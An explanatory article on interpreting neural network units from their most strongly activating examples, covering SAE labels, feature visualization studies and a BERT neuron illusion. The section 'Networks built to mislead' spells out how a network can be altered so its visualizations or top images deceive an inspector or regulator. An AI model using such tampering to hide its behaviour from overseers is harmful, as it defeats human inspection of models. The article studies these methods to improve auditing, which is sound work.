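# Explaining models from their most extreme examples, and what that selection hides

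## How an explanation is built from extreme examples

A neural network learns a very large collection of unlabeled numbers from data, and interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of the network do. A common way to start is to pick one part, find the inputs that activate it most strongly, and write down what they have in common. If the pictures that most strongly activate a part of an image model are all of dogs, the researcher notes "dogs". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, calls this the simplest method for finding out what activates a component, and describes it as widely used despite several substantial problems.

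Researchers also use extreme examples to study things outside the network. To find out where a model learned a behaviour, they look at the training examples with the highest estimated influence on that behaviour. To find out what people like in a chatbot's answers, they look at the pairs of answers that differ most along some measured direction. They then use a few extreme examples to represent many more ordinary ones, and how well this works depends on how much the ordinary examples resemble the extreme ones.

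A *unit* is any part of a model that gives one number, its *activation*, for each input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word this broadly, to cover a single neuron, a direction in activation space (a weighted mixture of many neurons) and a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A unit is active, or "fires", when its activation rises above zero or some small threshold. A *monosemantic* unit responds to one concept and a *polysemantic* unit to several unrelated ones. Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic, which makes them hard to label.

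*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) are an attempt to get around that. An SAE is a small extra network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a few active features out of many. It is trained to rebuild the original state accurately while keeping nearly all its features at zero. The SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) had fewer than 60 nonzero features at a time, and one had 131,000 features in total. SAE features look more monosemantic than neurons, though the training doesn't guarantee this.

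### Score, rank, keep, name

The procedure has four steps.

1. Score every input in a dataset, or every pair of inputs, with one number.
2. Rank them by that number.
3. Keep the few highest, or the few highest and the few lowest.
4. Have a person or a language model name what the examples share.

Researchers have to choose how to score examples and how to show them to the explaining model. An image model usually computes a separate activation for each patch of a picture, so *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a version that combines the patch activations into one score per image, then takes the *k* images with the highest scores. Researchers may show the explaining model those images whole, with the inactive patches blacked out, or with a heatmap on top. For text, researchers cut a corpus into short windows. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens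 (words or pieces of words) through their models and showed the explaining model 40 examples of 32 tokens each.

Forty examples is typical, though the exact number seems not to matter much. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) gives its explainer 16, and notes that the tool Paulo and colleagues built defaults to 40 but performs about equally well with 10 to 60. Where in the ranking the examples come from is a separate choice.

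The wording of the naming step affects which labels count as correct. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses several prompts for features of image models. In one, the explainer must name the visual property that the highlighted regions share. In another, it sees high-activating and low-activating images and must name what consistently distinguishes the high ones. If every image in the dataset is a daylight photograph, "daylight" is an acceptable answer to the first prompt but not to the second. Including low-activating images therefore removes some bad labels, but it adds no information about images with intermediate activations.

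Extreme examples are a practical starting point because most inputs barely activate a unit. Paulo and colleagues put the activating contexts of an SAE feature at less than 0.01% of the total, so someone who read 10,000 random snippets would expect to find at most one that activated a given feature. Readers can also take in only a few examples, and the same limit applies to language models when there are millions of features to explain. Paulo and colleagues estimated a cost of $200 per million features with their short snippets; longer ones would have meant fewer examples or a more expensive explainer. Strong examples are also easy to interpret. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer only top-activating examples, the explanations were concise, specific and accurate for those examples, but often failed to capture the rest of the distribution. Drawing examples evenly from every tenth of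 the activation range could make the explanations too broad to mean much.

This readability also worried Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, because a striking picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it depicts the unit faithfully. They list three assumptions that such pictures encourage: that the example is representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a clearly defined job, and that the neuron's behaviour is representative of the network's. For individual examples, they recommend showing where the examples lie in the distribution of the quantity in question, which takes little work.

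### An invented feature with a clean top twenty

*Recall* and *precision* measure how well an explanation fits a unit. Recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that the explanation fits. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that fires only on the pets. "Animal" has perfect recall but 50% precision, because it also fits three images that don't activate the unit. "Dog" has perfect precision but 67% recall, because it leaves out the cat. Only "pet" has both perfect recall and perfect precision. They also note that the usual human check, in which raters see highly activating inputs and decide whether the label fits them, measures only recall.

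Even that recall is measured only on the strongest examples, and it can differ greatly from recall over everything the unit responds to. As an invented example, suppose a corpus contains 100,000 texts and an SAE feature is active on 2,000 of them. (Most real features are far rarer.) Concept A describes nearly all of the texts that activate the feature most strongly, and progressively fewer of those that activate it more weakly.

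| Active texts in the invented example, strongest first | Number of texts | Share about A | Texts about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 strongest | 50 | 95% | about 48 |
| The next 350 | 350 | 60% | 210 |
| The remaining 1,600 | 1,600 | 15% | 240 |
| All active texts | 2,000 | about 25% | about 498 |

A reader who opens the top 20 texts will find A in about 19 of them and reasonably label the feature "A". But only about a quarter of the texts that activate the feature are about A. Suppose the corpus contains 5,000 texts about A. The feature fires on about 498 of them, so the label's precision is about 10%.

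The label "A" is still informative as a description of a tendency. A text about A is five times as likely as an average text to activate the feature (10% against 2%), so texts about A make up about 25% of the active texts but only 5% of the corpus. However, someone who used the feature to detect A would miss nine in ten texts about A, and about three in four of the texts it flagged would be about something else.

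A common kind of test would not catch this. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) has a language model write an interpretation from the 40 highest-scoring examples, then checks the interpretation on the top 20 of those, mixed with 20 random controls. On the invented feature, a judge who recognised A perfectly would get about 19 of the top 20 and about 19 of the 20 controls right, for a score of 95%. If the 20 active texts came at random from all 2,000 instead, only about 5 would fit the label, and the score for the same feature and explanation would drop to about 60%.

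*DECODE* (2026) instead samples five examples from each of four activation-strength quantiles. For the invented feature, that would put roughly three texts about A among the five from the strongest quarter, and roughly two among the other fifteen. With only about five of the 20 texts about A, an explainer would be very unlikely to give A as the whole explanation, though it might well produce a vague one.

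### What the top twenty leave open

The invented feature's top 20 examples don't show what its weak activations mean, how often A appears without the feature firing, or whether a different dataset would have produced a different label. These questions require different evidence. Sampling from the whole activation range helps with the weak activations, but it can't measure how often A appears without the feature firing, because every example in the sample is one on which the feature fired.

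Weak activations might be fainter instances of A, or the unit might also respond to something else. The first reading is natural under a hypothesis described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that models represent concepts as directions and the size of the activation along a direction tracks the intensity of the concept. If this held exactly, the top examples would be the best ones to look at, because they would show the concept most clearly. The argument fails if the unit is polysemantic. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a popular model of polysemanticity in which the unit fires for one concept *or* another, so a label that names only one of them is too specific. In the invented case, 85% of the 1,600 weakest texts are not about A. They could be about a single concept B, about a dozen things, or about nothing a reader would recognise, and the top 20 texts give no evidence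 for one of these over the others.

Leavitt and Morcos also use the bell curve to give a mathematical reason to distrust peaks as summaries. In one dimension, most of the probability is near the peak, but in thousands of dimensions, almost all of it lies in a thin shell at a roughly constant distance from the centre. The single most probable point therefore looks nothing like a typical draw. If a neuron responds to random noise, a method that constructs its "optimal" input may return a plain grey square.

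Precision is the share of texts fitting an explanation that activate the unit. Measuring it requires texts where the concept appears but the unit doesn't fire, which a list of activating examples excludes. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such texts by generating new ones. For each SAE feature, they collected 15 activating snippets (ten of them from the very top of its activation range), had a language model write ten new texts with the same character, and counted how many activated the feature. They call this share sensitivity. It is close to precision, but it is measured on texts that resemble the examples rather than texts that fit the explanation. Of 1,347 features with high scores on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Poor imitation does not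 seem to explain most of these failures, because annotators who did not know each text's origin rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

Only about 6% of the well-scored features had this problem badly, but that figure probably makes SAEs look somewhat better than they are. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping the rare ones and those that failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler features. Most of the imitations were also of top examples, where a feature is most reliable.

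A concept can also appear in a form that the top examples never contained. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory where language models write feature labels from top-activating examples, and tested them on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. The test used only features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. These features missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English rewording. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Serbian Cyrillic as in Serbian Latin, although a fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss. Neither gap was apparent from the labels. Karne treats the gap between languages as an upper bound, because selecting features that fire on English and Russian favors those languages.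 This selection does not bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts.

A unit's top-activating examples are drawn from a particular collection of text, and the choice of collection can determine whether the unit has any examples at all. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in their 131,000-feature SAE never fired in 10 million tokens of one web corpus. On a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%. A unit that fires in two datasets may still appear to mean something different in each, as one neuron in the language model BERT did.

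van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far such choices move the scores that researchers give to explanations. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explaining model and the phrasing of the explanation, and compared the effect with that of changing the SAE's design. For one common score on the small model Pythia-160M (how well a language model can predict the activations from the explanation), the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and SAE design for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features on one general web corpus overlapped with the ten best on another less than chance would predict. These results concern the verdict on an explanation more than its content, since the explanations themselves stayed similar in wording throughout. And a feature that scores well on web pages and badly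 on computer code may just be a feature about web pages. That excuse does not work for two corpora of general web text.

### Why pairs are harder

Researchers who study preferences apply the four steps to pairs of responses. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, pick five pairs with large values of a feature, and ask a language model which concept most clearly distinguishes the two responses. But two responses with a large gap between them usually differ in many ways at once.

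Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, state the problem for human choices in general. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes and the liberal arts, and probably does not care that Brown comes first in the alphabet. People make that inference without noticing. The standard statistical model of preference has no such instinct. It represents each option $a$ as a vector $\phi(a)$ and gives the probability that someone prefers $a$ to $a'$ as

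$$P(a \succ a') = \sigma\big(\theta \cdot (\phi(a) - \phi(a'))\big),$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights the person places on each dimension and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A single choice constrains only the weighted sum of the differences. Every dimension on which the options differ is a candidate cause, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used vectors with 4,096 dimensions.

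Picking the most strongly separated pairs tends to make this worse. If a score adds up contributions from length, politeness and formatting, the pairs with the largest gaps will mostly be those in which one response is longer, more polite and better formatted than the other. A reader asked to name the difference will pick whichever of the three is most noticeable.

Choosing pairs at random doesn't solve the problem. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), which builds preference data around explicit criteria, warns that a random pair may differ mainly in fluency or formatting, even where the criterion matters on average. It compares each pair's gap on the criterion with its gap in overall quality and discards pairs in which the criterion accounts for too little. Wojtowicz and colleagues sample pairs from several bands of distance, so they include mild disagreements as well as stark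 ones. They then prompt a language model for plausible reasons to choose each side and condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. This method relies on human ideas of what counts as a reason, and in two experiments with about 450 people each, it improved predictions of choices the model had not seen.

The cleanest comparison would use two responses that differ in a single attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) try to approximate this in *RATE* for reward models, which score responses and learn to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The naive method takes the average score of responses with an attribute and subtracts the average score of those without it. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the estimated effect of sentiment includes the effect of typos. *RATE* instead uses a language model to rewrite each response, flipping only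 the target attribute. Because the rewriter also tidies up other things, *RATE* has it flip the attribute back in a second rewrite, then compares the two rewritten versions, since both have been tidied in the same way.

To test the method, the researchers created a misleading correlation by adding typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel. They then estimated how much starting with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which should be roughly zero. The naive comparison showed a penalty for vowels that grew with the number of typos, and so did a comparison of originals with single rewrites. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the naive method also gave much larger estimates for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. The correction assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or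 removes the attribute, and it only works for attributes that a language model can actually add or remove.

It also requires someone to name the attribute first. Strongly separated pairs are a reasonable source of candidates. Movva and colleagues treat their own descriptions roughly as candidates. They say they cannot be sure that the features cause people's preferences, and they recommend looking at pairs with a range of feature values before deciding what a feature means.

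## Image models: the pictures a unit responds to most

Image models are convenient for testing how much extreme examples reveal about a unit. People can take in nine pictures at a glance, so researchers can run experiments with thousands of trials. Researchers can also either search a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most or use *feature visualization* to construct an image that activates it even more strongly than any photograph does.

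For almost any input image, software can work out whether making a given pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise a unit's activation, and by how much. These slopes together form the gradient. Feature visualization starts from random noise, moves every pixel a little way along the gradient, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times (gradient ascent). One step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a(x_t) - \lambda R(x_t)\big],$$

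where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ is the step size. $R$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. In most of the studies below, a unit is a *channel*, a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, and its activation is the average over positions.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that without a penalty, the image fills with fine-grained noise that excites the unit but doesn't occur in real pictures. Some researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image during the process. Others shift, rotate or rescale it slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up, or use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. Stronger constraints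 give more realistic pictures but make it unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the constraint. Olah and colleagues treat a plain dataset search as the strongest constraint, since it allows only existing images.

The usual reason for constructing images instead of using photographs is that photographs contain too much. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that is sensitive to feathers. Its top photographs would probably all show birds, so they would not show whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky. An image constructed from noise should contain only what raises the unit's activation.

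Gradient ascent usually returns one picture per unit, and that picture can mislead. For one unit, Olah and colleagues got an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Another unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars.

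They also point out that a dataset search can return examples from the whole range of activations, which shows what excites a unit to different degrees. Gradient ascent gives an extremely positive example and, when run in reverse, an extremely negative one. Like low-activating photographs, the negative example helps rule out bad labels but doesn't show what the unit responds to in the middle of the range.

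### Why the best image of static is a grey square

Leavitt and Morcos take their example of a noise-detecting neuron from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár. The neuron's "optimal" input may be a plain grey square. The arithmetic shows how far that square can be from static, the random speckle on an untuned television.

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ numbers. Suppose that zero stands for mid-grey, and that static is an image in which each number is an independent draw from a standard bell curve. With $d = 150{,}528$, the probability density of an image $x$ is

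$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\, e^{-\|x\|^2/2},$$

where $\|x\|$ is the image's distance from plain grey. The density is highest at $x = 0$, which is the grey square itself. But the squared distance of a random draw from grey is a sum of 150,528 squared numbers, each of which averages 1, so

$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 \approx 150{,}528 \quad\text{and}\quad \|x\| \approx \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388.$$

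The distance from grey has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so more than 99% of static images lie between 386 and 390 from grey. The density at the grey square is $e^{75{,}264}$ times the density at a typical piece of static, but no one will ever draw anything close to grey, because the region around it has so little volume. The volume at distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{150{,}527}$, which outweighs the falling density until $r$ reaches about 388.

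Suppose a unit's activation is the logarithm of this density. The gradient at an image $x$ is then $-x$, so each step of gradient ascent lowers the contrast a little, and the static fades to grey. A researcher who saw only the result might label the unit "blank image". A search through a collection of images of static would return static, because the collection contains nothing else. The penalties that make ordinary visualizations readable would make this case worse, because most of them suppress fine-grained noise.

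This invented unit shows that the input with the highest activation can differ from the inputs the unit normally responds to, and that the difference can be very large when the input has many dimensions. The example is not evidence of how often real units behave this way. Several groups have studied whether the difference matters for real networks by asking people to predict activations.

### Predicting a unit's response from nine pictures

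*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of extreme image on GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. These were photographs in some trials and feature visualizations in others. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and participants had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly.

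The ten participants picked correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with visualizations, and close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, with no reference images. They were more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline for the visualizations. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was larger (91% against 72%). When participants saw a single strongly activating image instead of 18 references, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 64% with a visualization. Experts in this kind of network did no better than lay people, and hand-picking units that looked interpretable made little difference.

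One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a unit behaves on natural images, so natural images are the right test. That seems correct, but the task only requires a participant to notice that one test photograph looks more like the references than the other does. Nobody has to describe in words what the unit does, as someone must in studies where crowd workers rate written explanations. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants got the right answer.

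Another supposed advantage of feature visualization is that it isolates causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, placing a square patch where it lowered the activation most in one and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and had to say which copy activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that the unit responded to a dog's eyes should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

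The experiment tested 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, who served as experts. Accuracy was about 68% with feature visualizations and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, which included top photographs and a mixture of photographs and visualizations. Blurring all but the most important patch of each reference photograph did not clearly improve accuracy. Participants with no reference images scored 60%, presumably because a patch over the main object in a photograph is often the right choice. The extreme images therefore raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points when people had to work out which part of a photograph activates a unit, compared with roughly forty for photographs in the earlier task, where people had to recognise which photographs activate it.

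### Less extreme test images

Both experiments used test images from the very top of the activation range. Borowski and colleagues say they did this deliberately to measure the best performance people could reach, and warn that the results may not hold for less extreme images. This limitation is serious for anyone who later uses the label, because most images a network processes are not near the top of any given unit's range.

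In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the photograph-picking task on a much larger scale and then varied how extreme the test images were. The main experiment covered 767 units in nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took part, and 76,000 of their responses passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, participants were about 80% accurate for every model, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even though it was almost a decade old. Participants were less accurate with visualizations than with photographs for every model tested with both.

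The 80% accuracy comes from a test whose "strong" images were all near the top of each unit's ranking. For each unit, the researchers set aside the 180 photographs with the highest activations as candidate references and used the next 20 as the strong test images. ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million photographs, so these 20 were within the top 0.016%. The task was to judge whether one of them resembled a sample of the first 180.

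They then reran the task for two of the models, taking test images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations but keeping the references from the very top. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With feature visualizations as references, it fell almost to chance there. The researchers didn't test visualizations at lower percentiles because scores with them had already been fairly low in the easy version. With photographs as references, accuracy kept falling as the test images became less extreme. High accuracy on a unit in the easy version did not reliably carry over to the harder ones, so it was a poor guide to whether a label for that unit would still fit less extreme images.

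A photograph at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations still ranks about 12,800 places below the top. People who had seen the best examples were already struggling at that level, even though more than 98% of the dataset activated the unit less.

The harder test might be unfair if a unit had one cluster of very strong activations and a separate cluster of moderate ones. The references and the test images might then show two different behaviours, and participants could hardly be expected to infer the second from the first. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations formed a single hump that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the unit to behave similarly at both levels. But the histograms they show are for 15 units in GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models in the harder test. A smooth histogram also doesn't rule out several behaviours, because a unit that responds strongly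 to cats and more weakly to cars could still produce one if the two sets of activations overlapped. Even if the test was unfair for such a unit, its top images would still be misleading, because they would leave out its second behaviour.

People may have understood the feature but found it harder to see when it was faint, which would be less worrying. The experiment can't distinguish this from a real change in what the unit responds to. For someone who wants to predict activations, the two have much the same effect.

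Experiments like this are expensive; the 2023 study cost about $12,000, mostly in payments to crowd workers. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with a simple rule that picks the test image most similar to any of the nine references. They measured similarity in average colour, in visual structure as another neural network represents it, or in category label. The structural measure matched people's choices in the earlier study moderately well for early layers of one network and less well for later layers, so they concentrated on an early layer.

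The rule also became less accurate as the researchers moved from the strongest images towards the middle of the activation range. In this version they also restricted the reference images to the narrower range, so a mismatch between extreme references and ordinary test images can't fully explain the drop. Part of the drop is surely unavoidable, because images from a narrow band in the middle have similar activations and are harder to tell apart.

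Klindt and colleagues also tested directions in activation space instead of single neurons. They found these directions by grouping images with similar activation patterns. The directions were more predictable than neurons at every level of difficulty and on all three measures of similarity. Some of the trouble with top images therefore comes from the choice of unit. A neuron that mixes several features will look more coherent in its top images than in images that activate it less, while a better-chosen direction can stay readable over more of its range. However, the gap between neurons and directions also appeared in untrained networks, so it doesn't necessarily reflect anything a network has learned.

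### Networks built to mislead

All of these experiments used unmodified networks. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether someone could build a network whose feature visualizations were unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They had in mind a company that wants to hide something about its model from a regulator who inspects it using visualizations.

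They found two ways to do this. The first adds a small circuit to the network. Suppose that one existing unit, with activation $F$, responds to feathers and another, with activation $D$, responds to doughnuts. The circuit also needs a detector $E$, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualization. This is an easy distinction to learn, because a visualization begins as noise and never looks much like a photograph at any stage. The circuit then computes

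$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C,$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. Take $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 5$. On a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is 0, $C$ is 5, and the new unit's activation $A$ equals the feather activation. On a visualization, $E = 0$, so $B$ is 3, $C$ is 0, and $A$ equals the doughnut activation. Gradient ascent starts from noise, where $E = 0$, so it follows the doughnut unit all the way and draws a doughnut. On photographs, the unit responds only to feathers.

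Geirhos and colleagues copied this circuit for every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer and shuffled the visualizations among the units. In another version, they made the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The detector was right 99.5% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The second method needs no detector, because visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything photographs produce, and that dominate beyond that point. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then produced nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. This method would mislead anyone who studies only activations outside the natural range, which feature visualization deliberately produces. In the 2023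 human experiment, for example, each visualization had to activate its unit at least as strongly as the photograph that activated it most.

One objection is that nobody adds a circuit to a normal network to fool visualizations, and gradient descent wouldn't be expected to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues accept that most developers have good intentions, and that an inspector who knew about a particular trick could easily detect it. But they argue that a method for inspecting models shouldn't depend on the developer's good faith, and that a developer could respond to each new detector with a new trick. This is a good argument for a regulator, but it gives a researcher who trained the network herself no particular reason to worry. The more important question for her is whether an unmodified network also processes visualizations and photographs along different paths.

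To find out, they used the last layer of the ordinary GoogLeNet, where each unit corresponds to a known class. They chose ten classes at random and generated ten visualizations for each. If a "cat" visualization shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate the earlier layers in a similar pattern to cat photographs. They measured similarity with a rank correlation, rescaled for each layer so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

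The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A score near 0 means that a cat visualization was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The visualizations' unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores. When the researchers used photographs from two other datasets, one containing only objects outside ImageNet's classes, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

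Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their result supports a slightly narrower claim, because it covers one network, one visualization method, and only units in the last layer. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a good drawing of a cat needn't have the same edges and colours as a photograph of one. The low scores in the middle layers, which respond to textures and parts of objects, are harder to dismiss. Still, a visualization can lead a person to the right label even if the network processes it differently from natural images, and the 82% accuracy in the first human experiment suggests that this often happens. The check gives a reason not to treat the picture as an account of the mechanism, so Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. A misleading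 picture can also pass the check. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit for grass might produce a realistic cow on grass, which would pass.

### How little a maximum determines

Better visualization methods might pass the check, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer from a perfect one. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect visualization shows the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both activation values. The task is to predict $f(x)$ for some other image $x$.

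A person can always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, and the error will never exceed half the range. The theorem says that for many kinds of function, no method of reading the visualization can guarantee anything better. Two functions of a single pixel show why:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\; 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\; 2x).$$

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so they have the same visualization. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs to 1, while the second climbs to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At $x = 0.5$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The visualization doesn't show which function is the real one, so it can't be used to tell whether $f(0.5)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

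Both functions never decrease and consist of straight pieces, and a small neural network can compute either exactly. The theorem therefore still holds for someone who knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, that training minimised an average error, or that the activation never decreases as the input rises. Knowing that the function is convex (curving only upwards) reduces the guaranteed worst-case error from half the range, but to no less than a quarter. Knowing a strict enough limit on how fast the activation can change also helps. Exact prediction is possible for constant functions and for straight lines in a single variable, but these are of little use for describing an image model.

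The theorem is about guarantees and worst cases. It requires accuracy on every possible input, including images no camera would produce, and uses no information about which functions training tends to find. People did beat chance in the experiments, which is consistent with the theorem because a reader can be right about some functions even if the same reading would be wrong about others with identical extremes. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't yet know how often ordinary training produces functions that would be misread in this way.

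The theory predicts that simpler functions should be easier to interpret from a visualization. The researchers tested this on 84 units from the 2023 human experiment by measuring how sharply the path of gradient ascent turned at the start. Units with straighter paths were somewhat easier for people to interpret (an absolute rank correlation of 0.36). But a second measure of straightness, taken over the whole path, showed no relationship with ease of interpretation, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

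The same reasoning applies to photographs. Two functions can agree on their ten strongest images and differ on the eleventh, so a longer list of maxima doesn't show how the unit behaves on other images. Top photographs have the clear advantage of passing the processing check automatically, because they are natural images and the network processes them as such. If nobody has tampered with the network, they also accurately show some of the inputs that excite the unit.

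Someone can also tamper with a network to change which dataset images activate a unit most. Nanfack and colleagues (2024) did this while keeping the unit's feature visualization the same. Geirhos and colleagues describe that attack as complementary to their own, and say their second method could do something similar if the extra units switched on at, say, the 95th percentile of natural activations. This would hide the tampering less well than the original method, which left the unit's responses to photographs unchanged, because the unit would now behave differently on the strongest 5% of photographs. But an inspector who looked only at the top nine would see the planted images and have no reason to check the other 95%. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend combining visualizations with other methods, including dataset photographs, but they warn that even this combination may be unreliable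 because someone can manipulate the top photographs too.

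## A BERT neuron that meant something different in each dataset

The top examples of neurons in BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, could mislead even though nobody had tampered with the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran questions from Quora through the model and looked at the sentences that activated neuron 221 most. These asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" seemed a good label. On passages from Wikipedia, the same neuron's top sentences described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

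A broader label, such as proper names, might cover all three, since each of the nine sentences the paper prints contains one. But names are common in all these collections, and nine sentences are too few to tell whether the neuron responds to them. People who look at a few sentences for long enough will usually find something the sentences share, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how often readers find patterns in random sentences.

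### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, $e$. The activation of a sentence along a direction $v$ is the dot product

$$e \cdot v = \sum_{i=1}^{768} e_i v_i.$$

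For a neuron, $v$ is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so the activation is one of the 768 numbers. A random direction mixes all 768 in arbitrary proportions. The researchers ranked the sentences in a corpus by their activation along each direction, of both kinds, and kept the top ten. For comparison, they drew sets of ten sentences at random.

Two annotators looked at each set. They knew which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

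| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 | 3 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 | 14 |

Random directions therefore produced patterns about as often as neurons did. The patterns were also about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Some of a neuron's patterns may have come from the same corpus, because one set of ten sentences could contain several.

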